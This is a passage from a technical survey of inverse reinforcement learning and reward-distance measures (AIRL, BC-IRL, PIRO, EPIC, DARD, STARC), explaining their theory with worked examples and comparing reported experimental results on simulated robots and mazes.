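Usually q can't be calculated, so the discriminator has to learn the whole ratio. When the generator is a policy, q can be calculated, and the discriminator only has to learn p. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) replaces p with exp(R)/Z and proves that training this discriminator is equivalent to guided cost learning. The discriminator's optimal Z is the sampling estimate above, the gradient for the reward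 is the same as in guided cost learning, and the generator's objective is the reward plus an entropy bonus.

Filling in q also preserves the reward. Once the imitation is perfect, the best discriminator outputs ½ for every path, so an ordinary discriminator network contains no information about the task. In the special form, the output is ½ only if exp(R)/Z equals q, so R still records which paths the demonstrator prefers.

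### Adversarial IRL

Judging whole paths worked poorly in practice. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a simulated four-legged "ant" trained this way scored 461, against 1,538 for the demonstrator. Their own method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), judges single steps and scored 1,239. Its discriminator is

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / [exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s)]

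where π is the current policy and f is the function to be learned. Training alternates between teaching the discriminator to tell demonstrated steps from the policy's steps and improving the policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D). This expression simplifies to f − log π(a | s), which is f plus a bonus for randomness.

When training succeeds, D is ½ everywhere, so f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. For the noisy demonstrator in the three-place world, f is −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 for moves to A, B and C. Under the maximum causal entropy model, this logarithm is the action's *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much the action's value exceeds the state's overall value. An agent trained on the advantage imitates well, but the advantage depends on where actions lead in the training environment.

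Fu and colleagues give an example of a reward that produces the right behaviour only until the environment changes. From a starting state, action a leads to a good place worth 1 and action b to a bad place worth −1, and from either the agent returns to the start. A reward of 1 for taking action a and −1 for taking b produces the same behaviour. If the environment changes so that a leads to the bad place, an agent trained on the second reward keeps choosing a and loses 1 each round. Potential shaping is harmless under any dynamics as long as the reward can depend on the next state. A reward that depends only on the state and action has to include the value of the place the action normally leads to, and this value is wrong once the action leads elsewhere.

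AIRL therefore splits f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The first, g, is the reward to keep. The second, h, has the form of a potential and is there to absorb the shaping, so that g does not have to. Fu and colleagues prove that g then equals the true reward plus a constant, under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the current state, and so does g.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
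- Training reaches its optimum, with a demonstrator that follows the maximum entropy model.
- The dynamics are *decomposable*: a chain connects any two states, in which each state and the next can both follow directly from some common state.

The proof takes a few lines. At the optimum f is the advantage, which with certain outcomes is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting the two expressions for f equal and collecting the terms gives

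[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)]

The left side doesn't involve s′, so V − h has the same value at every state that can follow s. Decomposability extends this from one group of successors to the next until V − h is the same at every state. Then h is V plus a constant, and g is r plus a constant.

A knight on a chessboard shows why the last condition matters. Every move takes it to a square of the opposite colour, so all the squares it can reach in one move have the same colour. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1 from the reward of every black one changes all returns from a given starting square by the same amount, so no demonstration can reveal the change. But if a new rule lets the knight stay where it is, an agent trained on the altered reward gains an extra 0.9 per step by staying on a white square.

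### What happened when AIRL rewards moved to new environments

Fu and colleagues tested the learned reward by training new policies on it in changed environments. The first test used random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state had a reward. The version of AIRL whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward. After the dynamics changed, this reward led to optimal behaviour, while the reward that also depended on actions led to behaviour little better than random.

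In the second test, a point had to get round a wall to a goal, and the opening moved from one side to the other after the reward was learned. The point reached the goal consistently only with the state-only AIRL reward. With the other rewards, it took the old route, which was now blocked. In the third test, the researchers disabled and shrank two of the ant's legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, and scored 130.3. The policy from GAIL, an adversarial imitation method that recovers no reward, scored −58.8 when moved to the damaged ant. Training on the true reward gave a score of 315.5.

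The learned reward got the damaged ant to move forward, which the other methods didn't manage, but the ant achieved only 41 per cent of the available score. Restricting the reward to states can also lower the score when nothing changes between training and testing. On a simulated running task, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,811 for the demonstrator. None of the continuous control tests measured how close the learned reward was to the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues later did this for AIRL, using a distance between rewards.

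### Rewards that work only where the policy has been

The recovery theorem applies to the reward at the end of a perfect training run. In practice, the reward changes only in response to the demonstrations and the policy's current behaviour. Early in training, the policy visits bad states that the demonstrator avoids, and the reward there falls. Once the policy avoids those states too, it provides no new samples from them, and updates based on other states can raise or lower the reward there.

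Fu and colleagues note in an appendix that the reward can lose the signal it gave to an earlier policy. This makes it hard to use for training from scratch, because a new policy starts by visiting the same bad states that the earlier one did. To reduce the effect, they kept samples from the previous 20 rounds of training as further examples of what the demonstrator does not do.

*BC-IRL* (2023) measures the damage and proposes training the reward to teach the policy the demonstrated behaviour, rather than to separate the demonstrator from the policy. The policy takes one learning step on the current reward, and the algorithm compares the policy's actions in the demonstrated states with the demonstrator's. Because the learning step is differentiable, the algorithm can calculate how a slightly different reward would have changed those actions, and it adjusts the reward to bring them closer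 to the demonstrator's.

In the first experiment, a point moves to a goal in the plane, and the methods learn from four demonstrations of five steps each. For each method, the researchers scored three policies: the one trained alongside the reward, a new one trained on the finished reward from the same starting points, and another new one trained from starting points that did not overlap with the old ones. The scores are squared distances from the goal at the end of a run, averaged over three repetitions. The comparison includes a maximum entropy method that computes Z exactly on a grid, and f-IRL, a 2021 method based on how often the demonstrator visits each state.

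| Method | Policy trained alongside | New policy, same starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Exact maximum entropy | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Guided cost learning has the best policy, so anyone judging by the first column alone would choose it, but its reward is the worst at training a new agent, even from the old starting points. The exact method also does worse than BC-IRL, so sampling error may not be the only cause. That comparison is weak, though, because the exact method's result varies so much between repetitions (a standard error of 0.62). AIRL's result from new starts varies just as much.

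Plots of the rewards suggest an explanation. The four demonstrations form an X with the goal at its centre. The rewards from the maximum entropy family are high along the X and uniformly low elsewhere, while the BC-IRL reward slopes towards the goal from every direction. *BC-IRL* treats the X-shaped rewards as overfitting to the demonstrations. But a new policy trained on the AIRL reward came within 0.08 of the goal when it was trained for 15 million steps instead of 5 million. The AIRL reward peaks in nearly the right place but gives an agent very little help in finding that peak. Much of BC-IRL's advantage is therefore that an agent can learn faster from its reward. Potential shaping can also change learning speed, without altering the policy ordering.

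The gap persists on a harder task, in which a simulated arm with seven joints reaches for a point in space. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a cube with sides of 0.2 metres, and the hardest test drew goals from a cube with about 21 times the volume. New policies trained on the BC-IRL reward succeeded 76 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for AIRL's reward. Reusing AIRL's old policy gave 38 per cent, so training a new policy on its reward brought no improvement in this test. When goals came from a cube slightly larger than the original, the success rates were 100 per cent for BC-IRL and 96 per cent for AIRL. These experiments vary starting points and goals but not the dynamics, so they do not show how well a BC-IRL reward would work with a damaged robot.

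### Attempts at stability and simplicity

Training a reward and a policy against each other is also unstable, since each keeps changing the other's problem. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, set out to guarantee that no update to the reward makes the demonstrations less probable. They prove that the log-likelihood of the demonstrations after an update is at least

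L − Cε

Here ε is the largest change in the reward for any state and action, and C is a constant. L is the demonstrator's return minus the old policy's return, both under the new reward, apart from an entropy term that the update doesn't affect. The expression equals the current likelihood when the reward doesn't change, so choosing the reward that maximises it can never lower the likelihood. The proof assumes that the policy is exactly optimal for the reward at every stage.

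The constant is too large for the guarantee to be useful. In the three-place world, with a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 2, C is about 315,000. Changing the reward by at most ε can raise L by no more than 20ε, so the only update the bound allows is to leave the reward unchanged. The same holds for any discount factor, because C always exceeds 2/(1 − γ), the most that L can gain per unit of change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C makes the updates too small. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with an adjustable coefficient and trains the policy only partially between updates. The theorem does not cover this version, so the evidence for its stability is experimental.

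PIRO was tested on nine simulated tasks, most with a single demonstration, and beat a dozen other methods on eight of them. On a newer version of the ant task it scored 5,967, compared with 5,926 for the demonstrator and 991 for AIRL, but each round of training took 96 to 178 seconds, compared with 5 to 8 for AIRL. Chen and colleagues present these scores as evidence of reward recovery, but the scores measure only the policy trained alongside the reward, as in the first column of the table above.

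Benchmarks of this kind can also make a reward look better than it is. In many of them an episode ends when the robot falls over, and software often assigns zero reward to everything after the fall. Gleave and Toyer cite Kostrikov and colleagues' finding that a simulated one-legged robot learns seemingly competent hopping from a fixed positive reward at every time step until it falls. A method whose network can only output positive numbers could therefore do well regardless of what it learned from the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on episodes of fixed length.

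Chen and colleagues tested the reward itself in two small experiments. On a seven-by-seven grid, the recovered reward closely resembled the true one, which is the negative distance to a target. In a moon-landing game, they added wind and trained a new policy on the learned reward. This policy mostly landed safely, but they give no success rate for the game with or without wind.

A simpler approach rewards an agent for being near the demonstration, without inferring a reward function. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) compares four such rules. The simplest, minimum distance, sets each state's reward to the negative of its distance from the nearest demonstrated state. Segment matching divides the demonstration into consecutive stretches and compares each moment of the agent's run only with the corresponding stretch. The other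 two rules are more elaborate and use optimal transport, which pairs the agent's states with the demonstrator's so that the total distance is as small as possible. One ignores the order of the states, and the other roughly preserves it.

When agents learned from a fixed set of recorded runs, the simple rules did about as well as optimal transport. With a well-tuned learning algorithm, the total scores over nine locomotion datasets were 758 for minimum distance, 759 for segment matching, and 752 and 759 for the two forms of optimal transport, compared with 796 for the true reward. With a different learning algorithm on six maze datasets, minimum distance scored higher than the true reward, 404 to 390.

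The results were different when agents had to explore for themselves. On nine robot manipulation tasks, with two demonstrations each, minimum distance never succeeded. Segment matching had an average success rate of 46 per cent, or 49 per cent after smoothing, compared with 50 per cent for ordered optimal transport and 44 per cent for the unordered form. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure of minimum distance to states that are close to the demonstration but at the wrong stage of the task. For example, the starting position is itself a demonstrated state, so an agent that never leaves it collects the highest reward that minimum distance can give.

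The reward had this flaw in the recorded-data experiments too, but the learning algorithms hid it by keeping the agent close to the recorded behaviour. Dong and colleagues scored only the trained policies, and a policy could score respectably in those experiments even if its reward ranked standing still as high as finishing the task. The minimum-distance reward would also fail Fu and colleagues' moving-wall test, because its highest values would still lie along the blocked route.

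## Comparing rewards without training a policy, 2020

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers judge a learned reward indirectly. They train a policy on it and use the reference reward to score recorded runs of that policy, called rollouts. Gleave and colleagues proposed an alternative because of the faults they saw in this approach, which they call the *rollout method*.

A bad score may mean either that the reward is wrong or that the learning algorithm failed to maximise a good one. The AIRL reward in the *BC-IRL* experiments, for example, looked far worse after 5 million training steps than after 15 million. A wrong reward can also score well, since the swapped reward in the three-place world also sends an agent to A. Gleave and colleagues give a subtler case on a three-by-three grid, with two rewards named Path and Cliff. The two have the same optimal policy if every move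 succeeds, but if the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff accepts a penalty of 1 to stay away from squares with a penalty of 4. Rollouts on a grid without slipping can't reveal this difference, and in general rollouts provide no evidence about environments other than the one they are run in.

The method is also slow. Gleave and colleagues estimate that training three policies on each of five simple rewards takes about four hours, even when the task is only to move a point along a line. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids the method because, in its environments, training any policy takes a lot of computation and finding an optimal one is intractable. Instead, it compares how the learned reward and the reference rank a set of recorded runs.

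### Removing the shaping

Gleave and colleagues proposed an alternative, *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), which computes a distance between two rewards without training a policy. It first rewrites each reward in a standard form that removes potential shaping, a step called *canonicalisation*. It then correlates the two standard forms, which removes differences in scale.

The user first chooses one distribution over states and another over actions. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and an independent random next state, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. The standard form of a reward R is then

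C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

The terms γm(s′) − m(s) are potential shaping with m as the potential, and γm̄ is a constant, so the standard form has the same optimal policies as the original reward.

To see why every shaped copy of R has the same standard form, suppose someone shapes R with a potential Φ whose average is Φ̄. Each part of the formula then changes as follows:

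- R(s, a, s′) gains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
- γm(s′) gains −γΦ(s′) + γ²Φ̄, which cancels the potential of the next state.
- −m(s) gains Φ(s) − γΦ̄, which cancels the potential of the current state.
- −γm̄ gains γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄, which cancels what is left over.

In the three-place world, the doubled and shaped copy of the reference reward gives 9 for moving from A to C. With all places equally likely, the average reward is −5 for leaving C, 5 for leaving A, and 5/3 overall. The canonical value is therefore 9 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0.9 × 5/3 = −2. The reference reward depends only on the place of arrival, so canonicalisation subtracts its mean, turning (2, 1, 0) into (1, 0, −1). Its canonical value for moving to C is −1. The copy's canonical value is twice the reference's for this move and for the other eight.

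The formula does not use the transition dynamics, so its averages can include transitions that are impossible in the training environment. Gleave and colleagues allow this because those transitions might be possible in a different environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward can be inaccurate on transitions unlike those in its training data.

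### Measuring the distance

If ρ is the Pearson correlation between two canonical rewards, the EPIC distance between the original rewards is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The correlation requires a *coverage distribution*, a set of transitions weighted by how much each one counts. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. It equals half the root-mean-square difference between the canonical rewards after rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so EPIC still subtracts one reward from the other, but only after removing the differences that don't matter.

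The following table gives EPIC distances from the reference reward in the three-place world, with equal weight on all nine moves.

| Candidate reward for A, B, C | Correlation | EPIC distance | Regret while A is open | Regret once A closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled and shaped copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1.5, 0 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 to 10 |
| 2, 0, 1 (swapped) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
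| 1, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| −2, −1, 0 (negated) | −1 | 1 | 20 | 10 |

EPIC puts the shaped copy at distance zero, although it had the largest L2 distance of the earlier candidates. The swapped reward and the reward (1, 2, 0) are both at 0.5, although the swapped reward passes the rollout test while A is open and (1, 2, 0) does damage only while A is open. EPIC therefore measures how much two rewards disagree, but not whether the disagreement will matter in a particular environment. The distance is undefined for the zero reward, because correlation with a constant is undefined.

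For rewards that depend only on the state, EPIC reduces to the correlation formula applied to the raw reward values, as it does for most rows of the table. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) scores reward predictions this way.

Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC is a *pseudometric*. The distance is the same in both directions, and going from one reward to another through a third is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality). An ordinary metric would also require different rewards to be a positive distance apart, but equivalent rewards should be at distance zero. The triangle inequality is useful when the reference takes a lot of work to evaluate, for example because a person must judge each value. Researchers can build an easier-to-evaluate substitute within a distance ε of the reference and compare all candidates with that. Each candidate's distance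 from the true reference is then at most ε more than its distance from the substitute.

### What a small distance guarantees

EPIC also comes with a bound on regret. If an agent follows an optimal policy for a candidate reward at distance D from the reference R, its regret is at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the reference reward over the coverage distribution. The coverage constant K must be large enough that, at every time step, no transition is more than K times as likely under either reward's optimal policy as in the coverage distribution. If either policy makes a transition that has zero probability in the coverage distribution, no such K exists and the bound doesn't apply.

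The proof starts from δ, the average difference between the two rewards over the coverage distribution after both are canonicalised and rescaled. The average difference is then at most Kδ at any step of either optimal policy, and at most Kδ/(1 − γ) over a whole discounted run. The regret is at most twice this amount, because the candidate reward can give too low a return for the best policy and too high a return for its own optimal policy. Converting δ to the EPIC distance gives another factor of 2. The remaining factor of 4 comes from converting back to the original reward, since canonicalisation can make a reward up to four times as large.

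For the swapped reward, K is 9, ‖R‖ is 1.29 and the distance is 0.5, so the bound is about 930, while the largest possible regret in the three-place world is 20. The bound drops below 20 only when the distance is less than about 0.011. K can be much greater in larger environments. With equal weight on every combination of state, action and next state, it can be as large as the number of combinations.

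The bound is therefore more useful in the limit. As the distance approaches zero, so does the regret, in any environment whose relevant transitions the coverage distribution includes. A similar result holds for continuous states and actions if the rewards change smoothly. Rollouts provide no such guarantee. Skalse and colleagues later proved that EPIC does not meet a stricter standard for these guarantees.

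Gleave and colleagues point out that no reward distance can guarantee that a large distance means a large regret in every environment. If the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, all policies earn the same return and the regret is zero for any reward.

### The PointMaze experiment

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts the success of policies in PointMaze, the maze with a movable wall from Fu and colleagues' experiments. They learned rewards in four ways. They trained one network by regression on the reference reward's values, and another on preferences between pairs of short runs, using the reference reward to determine the preferences. The other two rewards came from AIRL, one with a reward network that took only the state as input and the other with one that took both the state and the action.

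They then trained new policies on each finished reward and scored those policies with the reference reward, averaging over nine repetitions. The table also includes Mirage, a reward designed to make the distance misleading. The three coverage distributions come from a policy that acts at random, an expert, and a mixture that switches between the two.

| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, expert coverage | EPIC, mixed coverage | Return of policy trained alongside | Return of new policy, same maze | Return of new policy, moved wall |
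|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

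Among the learned rewards, the two with small distances led to good policies in both mazes and the two with large distances led to bad ones. This supports EPIC, but four rewards in two widely separated groups are an easy test. The distance doesn't predict the order within the good group. The preference reward is farther from the reference than the regression reward, but its policy did better after the wall moved. That policy also did better than the one trained on the reference, presumably because of the kind of training noise that makes the rollout method unreliable.

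The experiment also does not compare the learning methods on equal terms. Regression and preference learning had labels from the reference reward on fresh samples from the coverage distributions, while AIRL had only an expert's demonstrations. Gleave and colleagues did, however, select the best of five AIRL runs.

### What the AIRL results show

The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as a policy trained on the reference reward. New policies trained on the same rewards in the same maze scored −27.3 and −30.7, so judging AIRL by its own policies would overstate the quality of its rewards. The distances under random coverage also indicate poor rewards, since they correspond to correlations with the reference of only 0.35 for the state-only reward and −0.20 for the other.

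Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards are reasonable on the transitions that AIRL's own policy makes, but not on those made by a policy starting from scratch. This fits Fu and colleagues' observation that AIRL's early training signal fades. One AIRL reward also depended on actions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the state-only reward failed too. Fu and colleagues had found that the state-only reward still worked after the wall moved. But Gleave and colleagues used a different implementation of AIRL, mostly with its default settings, so recovering the reward may depend on details that the theory leaves out.

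Later studies found the same failure elsewhere. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained new policies on IRL rewards for simulated robots, in the same environments where they had learned the rewards. The new policy for the four-legged ant got a negative score, and those for three other robots stopped improving well below the expert's level. They attribute this to newer methods adjusting the reward and the policy in small, alternating steps. In the early methods, the final reward had to work for a policy trained from scratch, but the newer methods don't guarantee this.

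Sapora and colleagues improved the results considerably by keeping the runs of all earlier policies as training data for the reward, averaging several reward networks that had each learned from a different policy, and occasionally restarting the policies from scratch. They then used a search procedure to find a shaping potential that made the reward faster to learn from.

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, gave AIRL an easier problem. A simulated robot arm already had a reward for completing its task, and AIRL only had to infer a second reward for how the arm should move, such as keeping to a target speed. AIRL's own agent learned the right speed, but a new agent trained on the finished reward did not, even on the same task with the same target. They propose learning one shared reward from several tasks at once. When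 they applied it to only one kind of task, new agents reached 82 to 93 per cent of the target speed on that task but only 20 to 50 per cent on others.

The problem also arises outside IRL. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards for a simulated running robot from preferences between stretches of behaviour. The longer they trained the policy that supplied this behaviour, the better it ran, but the worse a new policy did when trained on the resulting reward. They explain that a well-trained policy supplies mostly good behaviour, so the learned reward contains little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good. Expert demonstrations are an extreme case of such data.

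### Mirage and the choice of coverage

Mirage is identical to the reference reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the true goal does. An agent trained on it does about as badly as one trained on the worse AIRL reward. Under random coverage, however, its EPIC distance from the reference is only 0.017, lower than that of any learned reward, because a random policy rarely reaches the spot. An expert heading for the goal is even less likely to reach it, so the distance under expert coverage is practically zero. The mixed policy reaches the spot more often, because its expert actions take it round the wall and its random actions make it stray from the goal. Under mixed coverage the distance rises to 0.397, about the same as for the state-only AIRL reward.

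Coverage has the same effect in the three-place world. If the coverage distribution includes only moves to A and B, the swapped reward is at distance 0 from the reference, because both rewards are higher for A than for B. If the weights come from the noisy demonstrator, which goes to C 9 per cent of the time, the distance is 0.35 instead of 0.5. Demonstrations are therefore poor coverage for finding errors in a reward learned from them, because they contain few of the transitions where the reward is most likely to be wrong.

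Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but they also tested some deliberately bad choices. When the samples came only from a small square that excluded the goal, the regression reward had a distance of 0.705, almost the same as the state-only AIRL reward's 0.713. When they drew states and next states independently, so that the point seemed to teleport, the four learned rewards kept their order, but their distances were all between 0.40 and 0.63.

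Gleave and colleagues note that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including rollouts, can predict only from the transitions it visits. But training a policy searches for high reward, so it can find wrongly high rewards that a fixed sample misses, as it did with Mirage. Policy training and comparison on a fixed sample therefore complement each other, and they recommend reporting both.

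### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two baselines they devised. One, *episode return correlation*, applies the Pearson distance to the returns of whole runs. It is easy to compute, but shaping changes each run's return by an amount that depends on the starting state. If the starting state varies, a suitable shaping potential can bring the distance between any two rewards close to 0 or 1. In the point-on-a-line task, the distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56 by this measure.

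*Nearest point in equivalence class* rescales and shapes one reward to match the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. Outside small environments, this requires an approximate search, which gave a distance of 0.58 between the same two equivalent rewards. The method took over eight hours for 25 comparisons, while a quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds. It was also much more sensitive to coverage. In PointMaze, it put the state-only AIRL reward 96 times as far from the reference as the preference reward under random coverage, but only twice as far under expert coverage.

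### How well the distance predicts training

EPIC needs a reference reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) notes that EPIC alone therefore gives little insight into rewards learned for real-world use. Researchers still use it on benchmarks. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, reports that fine-tuning vision-language models brought the rewards they produce closer to the reference in every environment tested.

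*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) provides a harder test of EPIC's predictive value. It benchmarks systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. On ten robot manipulation tasks, the rewards from four such systems had average EPIC distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four other simulated control tasks, the averages were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74. EPIC distance thus distinguished the systems' rewards from random ones, but it didn't predict which of those rewards would produce the best policy. A useful predictor would have a strongly negative rank correlation with the benchmark score, but the correlation was −0.08 on the manipulation tasks and +0.08 on the other four.

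Part of the reason may be that the transitions came only from competent policies, so they left out most of what an untrained agent encounters. EPIC is also designed to ignore shaping, which can determine how much an agent learns in a limited number of steps.

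## Later distances between rewards, 2022 to 2025

In the three-place world, an agent in A that chooses "go to A" always ends up in A. A reward function R(s, a, s′) still assigns a number to making that choice and landing in B. Suppose a learned reward equals the reference everywhere except there, where it is 9 too high. No agent can collect the extra 9, so every policy has the same return under both rewards.

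With equal weight on the nine possible moves, EPIC nevertheless puts the two rewards about 0.20 apart, farther than the 0.14 for (2, 1.5, 0), which does order policies differently. The error comes from canonicalisation, where EPIC averages the reward for leaving A over all nine combinations of action and next place, including impossible ones. The 9 raises this average by 1, which distorts the canonical reward of every move into or out of A.

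### Using only transitions that can happen

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* argues that learned rewards have this problem all the time. A network trained on a home robot's real movements has never seen the robot teleport across a room, so its reward for doing so is arbitrary. Wulfe and colleagues therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which takes next states from a model of the transition dynamics, whereas EPIC pairs states at random. DARD transforms each reward R(s, a, s′) into

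R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S″)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S′, A, S″)]

Here A is a random action, S′ is a state reached by taking a random action in s, and S″ is a state reached by taking a random action in s′. As in EPIC, the distance then comes from the correlation between the two transformed rewards. Potential shaping still cancels, because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For example, the second term contributes γ²Φ(S″) and the last term contributes −γ²Φ(S″).

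The last term is the weak point because a move from S′ to S″ may be impossible. S′ follows s and S″ follows s′, so on a line where the agent moves at most 1 per step, S′ and S″ can be 3 apart. Wulfe and colleagues accept this because such moves are much closer to real ones than the random pairs EPIC uses.

In the three-place world, each "go to" action works from every place, so DARD's averages contain only possible moves. Its distance for the altered reward is therefore 0, provided the coverage distribution also leaves out impossible moves. With equal weight on all 27 combinations of place, action and next place, the distance would be 0.53 for DARD and 0.45 for EPIC, because both would then compare the faulty value directly.

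Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in Reacher, a simulated arm that reaches for a target. They learned some rewards by regression on a shaped version of the reference reward and others from preferences between runs, then trained a policy on each. The distances below use transitions from a policy that acts at random, and all numbers are averages over five repetitions.

| Reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return of policy trained on it |
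|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped reference | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped reference with noise on impossible transitions | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression on randomly re-paired transitions | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Regression on real transitions | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranks the preference reward closer to the reference than the regression reward, although the preference reward's policy earned less than half as much. DARD ranks the two correctly. EPIC's result is more like a tie than a reversal, since its two distances differ by only about 1.5 standard errors, compared with almost 5 for DARD. DARD also kept the right order on transitions from an expert. But its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 are close together for rewards whose policies earned 82 and 33, so the order of the distances was more informative here than their size.

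The re-paired regression supports the diagnosis, since the network's EPIC distance fell to 0.027 when it learned from the same kind of random pairs that EPIC uses. IRL can't use this fix because it requires someone to label impossible transitions with rewards, and demonstrations contain no such labels.

The effect was larger in Bouncing Balls, where an agent steers to a goal among moving balls. The regression reward's EPIC distance from the shaped reference was 0.690, almost as large as an unrelated reward's, although a policy trained on the regression reward scored as well as one trained on the reference. Its DARD distance was 0.028. Wulfe and colleagues chose network inputs that make errors on impossible transitions especially large, including a squared distance between s and s′, so this test doesn't show how badly EPIC usually fails.

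They also generated 128 random rewards for Reacher by varying the weights on distance, effort and a bonus for reaching the target. Smaller DARD distances generally went with higher returns. Some rewards had a small distance but a low return, because they were so sparse that the agent needed more training time. A distance designed to ignore shaping can't detect this problem.

### Where DARD fails

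DARD did badly in PointMaze, the maze that Gleave and colleagues had used to test EPIC. Its distance between a regression reward and the reference was 0.195 under random coverage and 0.480 under expert coverage, compared with 0.015 and 0.034 for EPIC. DARD subtracts the rewards of neighbouring transitions, and in this maze a short step hardly changes the reward, so the difference is mostly the network's noise. When Wulfe and colleagues made each step five times as long, DARD's distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048.

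They had already adapted Reacher to suit DARD for the same reason, by lengthening its steps and adding the bonus for reaching the target. Reacher is one of the two environments in which DARD beat EPIC.

DARD also depends on the quality of the transition model. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts collisions. Two rewards that differ only in how they treat collisions might look equivalent under that model, unless the recorded data contain some collisions. A milder version of this problem occurred in Reacher, where the learned model overestimated how far the tip of the arm would be from the target after each step, and so produced fewer of the borderline cases on which the rewards differed. As a result, replacing the simulator with the learned model lowered the preference reward's distance under expert coverage from 0.251 to 0.210.

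### STARC

Wulfe and colleagues did not prove that a small DARD distance implies a small regret. Skalse and colleagues designed their distances around such a guarantee. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances with three steps:

1. Canonicalise both rewards with a linear function that gives the same result for two rewards exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
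2. Divide each result by its size, measured by any norm. If the result is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the two results with a norm, or with any metric that stays within constant factors of one.

EPIC and DARD remove potential shaping but not S′-redistribution, while STARC distances remove both. The extra 9 on an impossible move is a case of S′-redistribution, so every STARC distance between the original and altered rewards is 0, whatever the coverage. More generally, a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards order all policies the same way. Unlike EPIC, STARC distances are also defined for the zero reward. With the Euclidean norm in both steps, they range from 0 to 2, and the zero reward is at distance 1 from any reward that distinguishes between policies.

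The canonicalisation that Skalse and colleagues recommend for practical use is *value-adjusted levelling* (VAL):

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

S′ is a next state drawn from the real dynamics, and V is the value function of any fixed policy, such as a random one. Averaging over S′ removes S′-redistribution. Shaping the reward with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s) in every state s, so the change in γV(S′) − V(s) cancels the shaping term in R.

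EPIC's canonical form is the same expression without the averaging, with the value function computed for an imaginary world where every action sends the agent to a random state. There, V(s) is the average reward for leaving s plus a constant, and substituting this gives EPIC's formula. The random moves include transitions that are impossible in the real environment, so the formula includes their rewards too.

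### Soundness and completeness

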